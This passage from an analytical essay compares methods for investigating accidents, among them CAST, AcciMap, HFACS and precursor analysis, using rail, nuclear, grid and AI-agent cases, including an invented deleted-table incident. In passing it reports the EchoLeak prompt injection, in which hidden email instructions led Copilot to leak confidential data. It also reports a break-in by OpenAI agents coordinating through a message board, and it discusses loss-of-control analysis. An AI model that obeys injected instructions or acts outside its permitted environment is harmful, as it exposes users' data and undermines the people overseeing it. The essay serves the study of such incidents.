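The investigator can't put a name in the last row. The sufficiency test also leads back to the unread inbox, but Why-Because Analysis lists a failure to act only if some procedure required the action. If the company had never made anyone responsible for the alerts, no procedure required reading them, so the analysis would not list the failure to read them. In CAST, the lack of a responsible person is itself a finding. It also affects the repair, because sending the alerts to a different inbox would achieve little if nobody had to read that one either.

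An investigator using CAST may also find that the words "test data only" were lost. The engineer's instruction was a control action that reached the agent through the scaffolding. An investigator who draws that path has to find out whether the agent received the whole instruction, but may never check this if the diagram shows only a single arrow from engineer to agent.

### AcciMap and HFACS

Other methods also cover causes above the level of events. An AcciMap, a kind of diagram that Jens Rasmussen originated, arranges causes in layers, with the accident and its immediate causes at the bottom and organisational and social causes above. According to HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, the aim is to fix faults in the system, not to reprimand individuals, and analysts have used AcciMaps on cases as different as contaminated drinking water and the SARS outbreak in Toronto.

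The aviation industry uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a checklist with four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An investigator who has found a pilot's mistake but nothing at the other levels has a reason to keep looking. HFACS lists the kinds of cause to consider, while an investigator using CAST must also draw who controlled what in the particular system.

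### The factors behind an agent's actions

None of these methods has much to say about why an AI agent sent a particular command. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for that question, drawing on HFACS and similar work. They divide causal factors into three groups:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding.
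- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task or setting, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something (observation), misread its significance (understanding), chosen badly (decision-making) or carried out a sound choice incorrectly (action execution).

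Cognitive errors come last in the causal order, and the other two groups explain them. An account that identifies only a cognitive error, such as "the agent misunderstood the request", is therefore unfinished. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do. If a factor fits more than one group, they advise using whichever label points to a repair.

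System factors can be hard to find even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem.

The worked case is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that didn't filter out the malicious text or stop the data from leaving. The contextual factor was an inbox that Copilot could read and outsiders could send email to.

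It is still uncertain what cognitive error Copilot made. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have recognized the commands as malicious and complied anyway. Public advisories do not settle this, and Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the logs and reasoning traces that might. The framework thus identifies a specific gap in the public account, although Microsoft has already fixed the flaw.

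The framework's list of factors includes ineffective scaffolding and an agent that forgets its goal. An investigator of the deleted table who works through the list is therefore likely to ask what happened to the engineer's instruction, which CAST is weak at bringing out. But the list has no obvious place for a backup inbox that nobody read, because the inbox was not part of the agent, its task or its tools. Someone investigating an agent incident would do well to use both CAST and the framework. Ezell and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they expect new kinds of agent to bring new factors.

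### Leveson's methods at AI companies

Researchers have recently applied Leveson's ideas to the companies that build the most capable models. Most have used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the counterpart of CAST for hazards that have not yet caused an accident. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI system and concluded that the method can identify causal factors that a less structured analysis may miss.

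There is also some evidence from industry. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison of STPA with HAZOP, a method in which a team considers deviations such as "no flow", at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had made 436 recommendations but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire, and the researchers concluded that the HAZOP had considered some causes inadequately. Leveson invented STPA, but she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and that most published ones have weaknesses.

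In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied AI coding agents inside an imaginary but typical AI company. They built its control structure from real companies' safety frameworks and from legislation, then looked for missing parts. Four control actions had no named controller: setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting an AI system. The sources also named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have such people without saying so.

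The Hugging Face break-in shows why the authority to pause matters. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run. A CAST table would list that advice under what they did, but the public still doesn't know what they believed about the message board, what they were responsible for, or who could have overruled them. The sufficiency test is less likely to expose these gaps, because other causes are enough to explain the break-in.

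The methods are also harder to apply to incidents involving several agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for finding AI-related causes in each part of a control loop, including the controller, its process model, the sensors and any delays. It covers only a simple arrangement and leaves systems with several agents for later work. An analyst of the Hugging Face break-in would have to decide whether to draw the agents on the message board as one controller or many, and drawing them as one would hide how the attack spread.

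The completeness test depends on which control structure the analyst draws. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards. A reviewer can see those judgements in the drawing, but the test checks for blank entries, so it would miss a controller that was never drawn.

### Two analyses of the Glenbrook collision

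On 2 December 1999 a commuter train ran into the back of the Indian Pacific, a long-distance passenger train, at Glenbrook, west of Sydney, killing several passengers. An electrical fault had turned two successive signals to "halt". The Indian Pacific's driver got permission to pass the first, went slowly through the next 1.1 km of track and stopped at the second. The signaller assumed the track was clear and let the commuter train pass the first signal too. Its driver had reached about 50 km/h when he saw the Indian Pacific roughly 100 metres ahead.

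The sociologist Andrew Hopkins summarised the causes of the collision in an AcciMap with 19 factors. It included four organisational "cultures": a preoccupation with punctuality, a reliance on complicated rules, the isolation of groups of workers from one another, and blindness to risk. Ladkin (2005) later reanalysed the collision in *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident*, using Hopkins's book for the facts.

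For the first graph, Ladkin used a narrow stopping rule that excluded organisations. Four of the graph's 14 factors were missing from Hopkins's map, including the failure of the telephone link from the second signal. Ladkin also divided what Hopkins called the "signaller's mistake" into three steps. The signaller did not find out where the Indian Pacific was, believed the track was clear, and gave permission to enter.

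The formal method exposed another gap. Hopkins had attributed the signaller's mistake to three standing conditions: the culture of punctuality, the signaller's lack of risk awareness and the absence of a board showing where trains were. Ladkin argues that if these had been enough, the signaller would have been making mistakes continually. The account also needed an event that set off the mistake, so Ladkin added the commuter driver's call asking to proceed.

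But Ladkin's first graph contained none of the four cultures. He found Hopkins's arguments for them compelling and added all four, along with underlying causes such as the break-up of the state railway into separate bodies. His full graph had 27 factors, including 18 of Hopkins's 19. He dropped the other, a train controller's focus on punctuality, because he saw no evidence that it had affected the collision.

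Among the 18 factors they shared, the two analyses had 20 causal links in common, 83 per cent of Hopkins's and 74 per cent of Ladkin's. The figures rose to 89 and 86 per cent after Ladkin revised Hopkins's map to address his own criticisms of it. This is weak evidence that independent analysts would agree, since Ladkin had read Hopkins first and made the revisions himself.

### Whether organisational causes have a limit

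Critics of this approach can object that culture, budgets, regulators and public pressure lie behind almost every event, so an analyst can always add another cause. Such causes are also hard to test. Nobody can say with confidence, for example, how the commuter driver would have behaved on a railway with less emphasis on punctuality. The Glenbrook comparison supports this worry, since nine of the 11 links on which the analyses first differed involved the signal failure, the culture of punctuality or the blindness to risk.

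For example, Hopkins attributed the signal failure to blindness to risk, because the signals' owner did not see that failures could cause accidents. Ladkin replied that a railway with a good rule for passing failed signals could reasonably tolerate some failures. He suggested that the cause was instead the break-up of the railway, which left one body paying for maintenance and another benefiting from it. Both explanations are plausible, and he left readers to choose.

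In her Moerdijk analysis, Leveson writes that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent the loss. Almost any accident fits that description, so her theory can't settle disputes about which organisational factors belong in a report.

The better reply is that analysts can make organisational causes specific enough to test. Hopkins used the same counterfactual test as Ladkin but called it "but-for". Hopkins blamed "archaic" telephones, while Ladkin noted that the Indian Pacific had spent more than seven minutes following the telephone procedure at the first signal and would have been well out of the way without that delay. Hopkins also called the rule for passing a failed signal inadequate, which Ladkin changed to the claim that the rule did not guide operations as intended. The evidence for this claim is good, since the rule required "extreme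 caution" and witnesses' guesses at what speed that meant ranged from 3 to 18 km/h.

CAST is similarly strict if the analyst ties each organisational factor to a controller, an unsafe action and a missing piece of feedback. The lack of an owner for the backup alerts meets this standard, because an investigator can check whether the company had assigned anyone and ask whether that person would have had the backup job repaired within nine days. "A poor safety culture" does not meet it until someone identifies a decision that the culture changed.

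Leveson also argues for including organisational causes, even when they are harder to prove, because repairing them prevents more accidents. The events in an accident are usually unique to it, whereas weaknesses such as poor feedback or careless management of change contribute to many accidents. That is a good reason to look for these weaknesses in every investigation, but showing that a weakness often causes accidents elsewhere does not establish that it caused this one.

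## The view that past disasters show which steps to look for

A weakness that caused accidents elsewhere gives the investigator something specific to check, but it may have played no part in the incident under investigation. Supporters of using precedent argue that failures spread in similar ways through reactors, power grids and AI agents, even though these have little in common as machines. For example, an alarm may stop working unnoticed, or a repair may fix only half of the problem. Some researchers doubt that lessons from older technologies carry over to AI, but the argument holds as long as they sometimes do.

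Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International who ran a digest of computer failures, made this case after a huge power cut in North America in 2003. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), he compared the power cut with the collapse of AT&T's telephone network in 1990, when a small flaw in a recovery process spread across the network, and that of the ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet, in 1980. "We keep having these things happen again and again," he said.

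Precedent is most useful where the other methods are weak. The sufficiency test does not identify the missing cause, and backward search can find only causes within its model, but an investigator who knows how earlier failures spread can draw candidates from outside the system. Most will be irrelevant, but checking one may take only an hour with the logs, and a cause that nobody looks for may be permanently left out of the report.

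### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was no longer under water, so it overheated and was severely damaged. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

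Some early investigations concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error. The operators did make the mistake, but they had reasons for it. They were trained to watch the water level in one tank, the pressuriser, and that level was rising, so they feared that the system was filling up. They also believed that the valve had closed because a light in the control room seemed to indicate it, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

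That light is the step an investigator could most easily overlook, because it worked as designed and would not appear on a list of failed parts. The plant had added it as a partial fix after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier. A high temperature in the pipe behind the valve can also indicate that the valve is open, but the temperature had been high for weeks, so it was a poor guide on the day. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

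Eighteen months before the accident, on 24 September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. There too the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, so the event had no serious consequences.

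Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and asked the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed the warnings on to the companies that ran the plants. The manufacturer had also not told its customers that valves of this type had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident.

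An investigator could explain the operators' mistake using only what happened in the control room, and the explanation would pass the sufficiency test. But the investigator would learn only from the earlier event that the industry already knew about the mistake and could have prevented it with a letter. Three Mile Island also led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue that some systems will have such accidents however well people run them.

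### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, 50 million people in eight US states and Canada lost power. The trouble began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines owned by the utility FirstEnergy touched overgrown trees and shut down at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and at 16:06 another line failed and set off a cascade across the north-east, in which each failure caused the next.

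FirstEnergy's operators did not see the lines fail, because their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14. Nothing on their screens showed this, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine and dismissed phone calls reporting problems on it.

A summary that mentions only the failed alarms would leave out the failed attempt to repair them. The server that ran the alarm software went down at 14:41. A back-up server took over the program in its stalled state and went down 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not check with the control room, which first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42. Two of the three lines failed between the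 restart and 15:42. By 15:46 it may have been too late to stop the cascade, even by cutting off a large number of customers around Cleveland and Akron.

Something similar happened at the Midwest ISO, the organisation that coordinated the regional grid. An analyst there switched off the automatic runs of a monitoring tool to correct an error in it. He fixed it, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch.

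It took longer to find out why the alarm software had stopped. The Blaster worm had been spreading for three days before the blackout, and many people suspected it. This precedent was misleading, because the worm attacked Windows and the alarm system did not run on Windows. Engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, worked through about a million lines of code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. According to The Register, they reproduced the crash about eight weeks after the blackout, and only by slowing the software with added delays. Two processes had changed the same data at the same moment, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This error could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and it had not happened in more than three million hours of operation.

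The official account also grew between the interim and final reports. In November 2003, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, listed three groups of causes, beginning with FirstEnergy's poor awareness of the state of its own grid. The final report in April 2004 added a fourth, a long-standing condition. FirstEnergy had never done the studies that would have shown how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to voltage collapse.

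GE (2004) disputed that the software fault was a cause, objecting that the operators still had access to accurate information. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry's reliability council, ruled out "the alarm processor failed" as a cause because it counted only the decisions, actions and omissions of people and organisations. That rule helps to establish who should have acted. But readers can't understand what the computer staff failed to check unless they know that the program froze, so a complete account needs to include both the software fault and what people did or failed to do.

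### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout. Its first major report, a 262-page document released in October 2025, set out the sequence of events but not the root causes, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* noted. The final report followed in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, described the cause as a combination of many interacting factors.

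The blackout was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no net work but affects the voltage. They also disconnect automatically if the voltage gets too high. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and other generators disconnect in turn.

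According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts was lost in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21 the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little power, but it could not bring down the voltage.

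The easiest step to miss in this case is the operators' successful response to an earlier problem. Earlier that day, power and voltage on the European grid had been swinging. The French and Spanish operators followed their joint procedure and damped the swings. Their measures reduced the load on the transmission lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. During the swings, low voltage had also forced the Spanish operator to disconnect some of its shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

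Several standing conditions made this dangerous. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. The higher limit left little room before generators began to disconnect. Many generators also had protection settings that did not follow the rules or suit the grid. According to the industry site Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had still shown that the grid could survive the loss of any one component.

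The public argument was mostly about renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, and that the government and some experts rejected the connection. Sanchez Molina writes in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout* that the panel's October report broadly agreed with the Spanish government's earlier account. Solar trade bodies welcomed the report's emphasis on poor voltage control, and PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* presented it as further evidence that renewables were not to blame.

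The final report does not fully support either side. One cause it lists is that renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Another is the poor performance of conventional power stations, some of which had not controlled voltage as the rules required. In June 2025 Spain changed its rules to let renewable plants help control voltage, which suggests that the fault lay more in how those plants operated than in the technology. The panel did not assign liability.

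In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a later blackout, in North Macedonia, to excessive voltage as well.

### Five steps that recur

The table sets out five steps that appear in at least two of the three cases.

| Recurring step | Three Mile Island | Blackout of 2003 | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose a signal or trust a misleading one | The light indicated that the valve had closed | The alarms stopped silently | No clear example |
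| Safeguards share a weakness | No clear example | The back-up server took over the stalled program | Many generators disconnected in response to the same rise in voltage |
| A repair is partial or has a side effect | The new light did not show the valve's real position | The restart revived the server but not the alarms | Damping the swings raised the voltage |
| A warning does not reach or persuade those who could act | The lesson of Davis-Besse never reached operators | Operators dismissed the telephone calls | No clear example |
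| A protective action spreads the failure | Operators cut back the pumps to avoid overfilling | Lines and generators shut down to avoid damage | Generators disconnected to protect themselves |

Three well-documented accidents cannot show how common these steps are. The list is useful as a reminder of what to look for, particularly the last three rows, which describe people or equipment doing something sensible. An investigator who looks only for failures and mistakes could easily miss them.

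### The list applied to the deleted table

In the invented case of the deleted customer table, the engineer's message to the agent contains the words "test data only". Like the light at Three Mile Island, the message shows what someone ordered and not what happened next, so an investigator who concludes from it that the agent had the restriction and ignored it could be wrong. The investigator should check whether the words were still in the agent's context when it sent the delete command. That check leads to the scaffolding's summary, a step that the sufficiency test would probably miss and that the first fault tree left out.

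Looking for a shared weakness also raises the question of whether the wrong connection setting and the failing backup job had the same cause. The fault tree treats them as separate events, but the failed migration could have caused both if the backup job relied on the same setting. The company's first report doesn't give the date of the migration. If it took place nine days before the deletion, when the backups began to fail, the investigator would have good reason to look for a connection.

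Someone may also have undone part of the failed migration but left the setting as it was, which asking about partial repairs would reveal. Asking about protective actions suggests why the company had no older copy to restore. Many companies delete backups on a schedule to limit storage costs and how much personal data they hold, and the schedule may have kept running while the backup job failed.

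The unread inbox is both a lost signal and a warning that reached nobody. Such gaps are common around AI systems. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI cloud services. The investigator should also ask whether the agent's supplier had heard of other cases of instructions disappearing in this way, such as the one in Summer Yue's account of her deleted emails.

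The list would have helped readers of OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face break-in ask whether anyone had noticed the agents' behaviour before and whether an earlier repair had fallen short. Both had happened, but the public learned this only in August. However, the list's relevance is easier to see in hindsight, and nothing on it points to the agents' mistaken belief about how the test would score them.

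### How the NRC measures a near miss

Investigators can use a near miss as a precedent only if someone has recorded it and recognised its importance. The NRC's special inquiry into Three Mile Island concluded that the agency and the industry had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an earlier, less harmful event that included some of the steps that led to a later accident.

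The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report certain events, and analysts enter each serious one into a risk model of that plant. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and leave the others at their usual probabilities. The model then gives the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core. An event normally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

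The invented case can show how this works. Suppose that a month before the loss, the same agent deleted a different live table, and the company restored it from a backup. Four of the five conditions for a permanent loss had then been met: the delete command (D), the wrong setting (S), the powerful credential (C) and the lack of a confirmation step (N). The only one missing was the absence of a usable backup (B). If the company has no usable backup on 2 per cent of days, the chance that the event would have ended in permanent loss (L) was:

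P(L | D, S, C, N) = P(B) = 0.02

Suppose also that the first four conditions occur together on one day in a thousand. The chance of a permanent loss on an ordinary day is then 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. On the day of the near miss, once those four conditions had occurred, the chance was 0.02, which is a thousand times higher.

The NRC uses a second calculation when equipment is out of action but nothing has yet gone wrong. For each day that the backup job is failing, the chance of a permanent loss rises from 0.00002 to 0.001. Over nine days the increase is:

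9 × (0.001 − 0.00002) ≈ 0.0088

All of these probabilities are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating them. It is more useful for an investigator to know which one condition was missing in the earlier deletion. Only the backup prevented a permanent loss then, so anyone investigating the later loss should find out what happened to the backup in between.

NRC analysts also include faults that come to light afterwards. In one of their examples, an emergency pump fails a test 20 days after a normal reactor shutdown, and it turns out the pump would not have worked on the day of the shutdown either. To find such overlaps, analysts read other reports from the same plant going back up to a year. They can still miss some, because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one back-up among several.

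This work needs few people because analysts screen out most reports early. In 2024, they screened out 141 of 165 event reports and examined the other 24, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

The scores are a poor guide to which near miss is most instructive. The NRC gives the Davis-Besse event of 1977 a score of one in a thousand, just enough to count as significant. More than 20 other events from before the accident at Three Mile Island score higher. The agency's short description of the event covers the stuck valve but not the operators' interference with the pumps, which mattered most at Three Mile Island. The programme also published its first major report in 1982, too late to warn of the accident.

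### Databases of AI incidents

Sidhu and colleagues found no comparable, widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. The closest substitute is the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public and includes cases of near harm. Other collections exist, but they overlap. May, Krüger and Leich combined four of them in January 2024 for *SoK* and got about 2,400 entries. After they removed duplicates and kept only the safety and security incidents that met their criteria, 240 remained.

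The AI Incident Database uses several taxonomies, or sets of categories, to make its cases easier to compare. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's taxonomy covers the harm done, while two others deal with causes:

- **Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and which technical failures made it misbehave. Annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential".
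- **The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy** records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the taxonomies covers the whole database in practice. Sorting incidents by hand is slow, so Mylius (2025) used a language model to do it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* and published the results on a separate site. The model gives a short reason for each decision, so readers can trace its mistakes. In spot checks, the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. Mylius gives no such figure for the causal categories, which matter more to an investigator.

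Even a perfect classification would help only a little with missing steps. Under the MIT taxonomy, the deletion of the customer table would be an unintentional act by an AI system after deployment. The same labels fit the Replit agent's deletion of a database and the loss of Yue's emails. An investigator could use the labels to find these cases, but could not tell from them that an instruction disappeared in one of the cases. GMF would help more, because an annotator could list a lost instruction as a potential cause before anyone had confirmed it.

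To find the steps, the investigator has to read the reports behind each entry, many of which are news stories from the first days after an incident. In the Cruise and Hugging Face cases, the early accounts left out important steps. A database that relies on early accounts will have the same gaps unless someone updates the entries. It would be a better source of precedents if each entry listed the intermediate steps in order and, for a near miss, what prevented the harm.

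## The view that no causal account can be complete

Sceptics think no investigator can give a complete causal account, for three reasons: causes go back without end, investigators choose causes to suit a purpose, and some causal pathways are unknown to everyone. These reasons often appear together but have different consequences.

### Causes without end

Someone can always ask "why" once more, however far back an investigator goes. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, cite earlier work by Freitag and Hale for the point that an accident has, at least in theory, infinitely many causes. This is true, but an account can still be complete between two dates, just as a list of British prime ministers since 1900 can be complete although there were others before.

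As Ladkin found, someone can also usually insert another cause between a cause and its effect. Between the agent's delete command and the loss of the customer table, for example, messages crossed a network and individual files changed. No report could include every such step, so an account needs a level of detail as well as a starting date. Once an investigator has set both, the endless supply of causes no longer prevents the account from being complete.

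### Causes chosen for a purpose

According to Cedergren and Petersen, the pragmatic stopping rule that Rasmussen described typically takes three forms. Investigators stop tracing causes when they run out of information, when a familiar abnormal event seems a reasonable explanation, or when a cure is available.

The investigation of the deleted table could end too soon for any of three reasons, none of which shows that there are no further causes to find. Most people have heard of AI agents deleting the wrong thing, so "the agent made a mistake" is a familiar explanation. The company also has an available remedy, because it can take away the agent's permission to delete. Finally, no log recorded the step in which the context was summarised, so the investigators have no information about what happened there.

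Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, write that if a failed component is easy to replace, investigators normally name its failure as the cause and stop there. They describe a lorry driver whose usual vehicle has broken down. He takes an unfamiliar replacement, which has faulty brakes and is then overloaded. His normal road is closed, the detour has a steep slope, and he loses control and hits a wall. A mechanic would probably blame the brakes, and a road engineer would probably blame the detour. Leplat and Rasmussen suggest that analysts should worry less about causes and look for changes that would have broken the sequence.

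The manuals that investigators follow may also shape what they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight of them. Each is based on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used "complex linear" models, in which several lines of cause and effect combine, and they generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its model's assumptions, and that those causes are the problems people then fix.

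That study compared manuals, so it is weak evidence about how much difference a manual makes in practice. Cedergren and Petersen's results suggest that the difference is small. They classified the causes in 35 railway accident reports from three Scandinavian investigation boards, two of which used formal methods and one of which used none. In all three, between 68 and 78 per cent of the causes concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of staff, and no more than 5 per cent concerned regulators, government or relations between organisations. Most of the investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, such as train driving, and Cedergren and Petersen think they concentrated on what they knew. This supports the sceptics' general point, but suggests that who investigates matters more than which manual they use.

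The number of causes varied far more, with medians of 78, 33 and 6 per report. Much of this variation comes from length, since the reports averaged 44, 24 and 13 pages and each board named between one and two causes per page. The number of causes in a report may therefore depend partly on how long the board's reports usually are.

Even so, purpose and habit decide only which causes go into a report. The faulty brakes contributed to the lorry crash whether or not anyone on the investigation could repair brakes. Two reports written for different purposes can both be right, and a reader can combine them. But if a report does not state its purpose, the reader cannot tell whether a factor it omits played no part in the accident or merely didn't interest the investigator.

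A poor choice can also do harm. *Causal Analysis* says that London Underground's managers regarded fires as inevitable in such an old and extensive system. They trained staff to detect and deal with fires but did not address the build-up of rubbish that caused them. Minor fires continued until the disaster at King's Cross station.

### Pathways that nobody knows

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes systems with two properties: interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads quickly. He argues that failures in such systems can combine to defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators, then cascade. He calls these accidents normal because they are unavoidable in such systems, even if they are rare.

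Nobody can list the combinations beforehand because there are too many. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Many accidents need more than three things to coincide, and some of those things may be harmless by themselves. For example, the agents' message board at OpenAI needed only the ability to write and read files.

Perrow does not apply the theory to every system. He writes that engineers avoid interactive complexity where they can in most systems, and that their redesigns make systems simpler in this sense. His example is the jet engine, which is less complex than the piston engine.

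*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on the website of the Bielefeld group behind Why-Because Analysis, questions one part of the theory, the idea that some accidents involve an unfortunate interaction but no failure of an individual part. It points out that an analyst can count the interface between two parts as a part too. In the deleted-table case, an analyst who considers only the engineer, the agent and the database may see an unlucky interaction. One who also counts the scaffolding that carries the engineer's message will see that the scaffolding lost three words. Counting interfaces as parts makes the failure easier to describe afterwards, but the analyst still has to know which interface to examine.

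The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 raised the same problem for fault trees, and for event trees, which run forward from a first failure. Two years later the NRC appointed seven experts to review the study, with Harold Lewis (not the philosopher David Lewis) as chairman. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing such trees. A real reactor has perhaps billions of logical routes from beginning to end, so analysts have to select a few, and their results are always open to doubt.

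Lewis and colleagues, however, considered the method sound and dismissed "by definition all such analyses are incomplete" as a superficial answer. They thought the useful question was whether the study had missed anything significant, meaning anything that would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. They disagreed about the answer. Nobody had found such a sequence since 1975, and several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced no recognised warning of one, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members concluded that any missing sequences would raise the estimated risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

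The accident at Three Mile Island happened six months later. Whether the study had missed the accident's pathway depends on how detailed the description of that pathway must be. According to Lewis and colleagues, the study had already identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Three Mile Island combined the two. But those broad categories alone would not have revealed the operators' mistake with the emergency pumps, which operators had also made during the near miss at Davis-Besse a year before the review.

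Perrow and the reviewers were mainly concerned with what people can foresee. An investigator has an easier task, because they only have to find one combination of events, which has already happened. Leplat and Rasmussen note that a tree drawn after an accident therefore has no OR gates. The tree for the deleted table would keep only one of its four minimal cut sets.

An OR gate that the investigator cannot remove shows that the evidence has not settled a question, such as what happened to the words "test data only". If nobody has thought of a pathway, it is not in the tree, and nothing there shows that it is missing. Unknown pathways are therefore a greater threat to an incident report than endless causes or differing purposes.

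### A claim of completeness that can fail

An investigator can answer the sceptics by claiming only that an account is complete for a stated outcome, within a stated boundary, at a stated level of detail and back to a stated stopping point. Analysts who use Why-Because Analysis already make this kind of claim, relative to the facts they collected. Leplat and Rasmussen report similar rules from Bruun and colleagues for merging diagrams of separate drilling-machine accidents. Analysts had to start from the same point, record the same level of detail, trace causes back to the same stage and use the same terms for the same events.

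Let K be the set of all factors that pass the counterfactual test for the outcome and fall within the stated limits, and let F be the set of factors in the report. The claim is then:

K ⊆ F

Anyone can disprove the claim that F contains every member of K by finding one member that is missing from F. The claim "This report includes all relevant causes" is much harder to refute, because the report's author can call any omission irrelevant.

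For the deleted table, the company might set these limits:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The permanent loss of the live customer table |
| Boundary | The agent and its scaffolding, the database, the backups and the company's staff, but not the training of the model |
| Level of detail | Separate events, settings, messages and duties, but nothing as small as a change to one file |
| Stopping rule | Follow each branch back to the last time that part worked as intended; if it never did, stop at the condition itself |

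It could then claim that, within these limits, the loss had the following causal factors and no others:

- The engineer asked the agent to clear test data.
- The scaffolding dropped the words "test data only" when it summarised the context.
- A failed migration left the connection setting pointing at the live database.
- The agent's credential allowed deletion, and no confirmation step interrupted the command.
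- The agent sent the delete command.
- The backup job had been failing for nine days, and nobody read the alerts.
- The company had already discarded its older copies.

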